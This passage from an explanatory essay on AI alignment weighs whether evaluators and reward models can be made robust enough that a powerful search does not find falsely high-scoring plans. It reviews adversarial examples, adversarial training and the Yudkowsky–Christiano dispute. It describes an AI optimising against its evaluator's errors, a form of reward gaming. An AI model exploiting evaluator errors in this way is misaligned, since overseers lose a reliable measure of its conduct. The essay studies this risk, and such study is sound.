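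Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, objects to any design in which an agent aims to have its plans rated highly. Such an agent benefits from every error in the evaluator, so its designers have to find all the errors before the agent does. Turner would rather train agents to care directly about what the evaluation is supposed to measure. He compares a child who cares about working hard with a child who cares about plans that his mother would rate as hard-working. Only the second child benefits from finding a plan that his mother would mistakenly approve of.

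If Turner is right, an AI system could behave well even though its evaluator scores some extreme examples wrongly, much as people pursue their values without seeking out whatever would trigger their strongest approval. But such a system still has to compare its options, and these comparisons may contain errors too. One participant in the dispute over faces expected that even AI systems that seem more robust would probably still go to extremes in pursuing their inner goals. Nobody has a reliable way to give a system a particular motive either, a problem that Grace includes in her outline of the case for worry.

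### Can more training remove the errors?

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether developers could make evaluators reliable enough for a powerful search. Yudkowsky expected any network trained by gradient descent on human labels to contain "weird squiggles", special inputs on which the learned function departs from what the labels were meant to convey. He did not expect anyone to have a competitive method without such errors by the time people tried to build human-level AI. He also thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

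Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to classify most photographs correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis (2024) reviews the evidence since then and leans towards Christiano, though he says he is not an expert. The answer depends partly on why adversarial examples exist. The same altered image often misleads several networks, which is evidence against careless fitting as the cause, because different networks should then make different errors.

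An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests that networks use real patterns that people don't notice. The idea is to alter pictures of birds until a classifier labels them as bicycles, and vice versa, then train a new network on them with the false labels. To a person, every training picture has the wrong label. The new network still does well on ordinary photographs, so the invisible changes must contain information that also distinguishes real birds from real bicycles.

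Justin Gilmer and colleagues found that errors can also arise without any hidden patterns. They trained a network to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. But its boundary between the spheres was wrong along most axes, so there had to be points it would misclassify.

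A simplified case with 500 dimensions shows how this is possible. The classifier multiplies the square of each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and answers "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. It is right everywhere only if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. Suppose half the weights are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2. A random point has many small coordinates, so the errors cancel. The total is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, so the classifier is almost always right on both. But where the inner sphere meets an axis with weight 1.2, the total is 1.2 and the classifier wrongly answers "outer sphere". A search can find such a point directly, although random testing would almost certainly miss it.

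Adversarial training is more encouraging. After Aleksander Madry and colleagues used it on a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier's performance collapsed only when changes to an image were large enough to alter the digit itself, such as by deleting part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4. Some meaningless specks remained, and Madry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack might still succeed. Davis thinks the most important clue is Gaziv and colleagues' finding that images optimised against robust classifiers also change what people see.

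Newer results on reward models are mixed. Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward model until their own search could no longer find readable text that it wrongly gave extreme scores. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, plausible word replacements still nearly always fooled reward models after adversarial training. Christiano's prediction assumes enough capacity and data, so neither result refutes it. Yudkowsky's prediction is also hard to refute, because a search that finds no errors may be weaker than the "powerful intelligence" he had in mind.

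### Correct labels for strange cases

Even if adversarial training works for images, it may be difficult to apply to human values. A reader's comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that to use the method, researchers need to know which changes an adversary can make and what the correct label is afterwards. For images, they assume that a slightly altered photograph of a lion still shows a lion, which gives them millions of correct labels without having to label the altered images.

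No such rule works for plans. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a treatment plan adds one character but may kill the patient, while rewording the whole plan may change nothing important. People would have to label the altered plans, which is slow, and the results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest they could be wrong about the strangest ones. Erdil's objection therefore applies to the training data as much as to the final test.

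The same reader suspected that adversarial training only treats symptoms, because networks rely too much on fine detail and a network trained against one kind of change often fails on another. Someone replied that large networks no longer rely on detail in this way, and that the problem may be specific to convolutional networks. The follow-up question was whether size alone had fixed it or researchers had corrected it on purpose. This matters for Christiano's prediction, because only a fix due to size would suggest that the errors disappear as networks grow.

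### Which disagreements experiments could settle

Soares's challenge is the easiest to take up. Researchers could search for the image that a face evaluator scores highest, mix it with real photographs, and ask people which picture looks most like a face. They would need to repeat this with several evaluators and search methods, because both affect the result. If the highest-scoring images looked human, that would remove one argument for pessimism, but it would not address Erdil's disanalogy.

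The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is also empirical. It would be useful to measure how much more search it takes to find a false extreme as evaluators get more capacity, data and adversarial training. If the amount of search grew a thousandfold each time the evaluator doubled in size, Christiano's view would look strong. If it only doubled, a developer could hardly prevent a powerful search from finding false extremes.

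Whether useful AI systems have to select strongly for high scores depends partly on technology and partly on what people will pay for. Developers already select for high scores when they train language models, though usually with a KL penalty. People's judgments of plans can be tested where the results eventually become known, as with business forecasts or medical treatments, but not for futures unlike anything that has happened.

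Experiments cannot decide which human verdicts should count. A person may approve of a future at first sight, reject it after a week of thought and accept it again after a year. Grace treats this variation as a reason for tolerance, because an AI system would only have to end up somewhere within the range of these verdicts. Someone who believes that most of that range contains serious moral mistakes would reject some evaluators that Grace would consider good enough.
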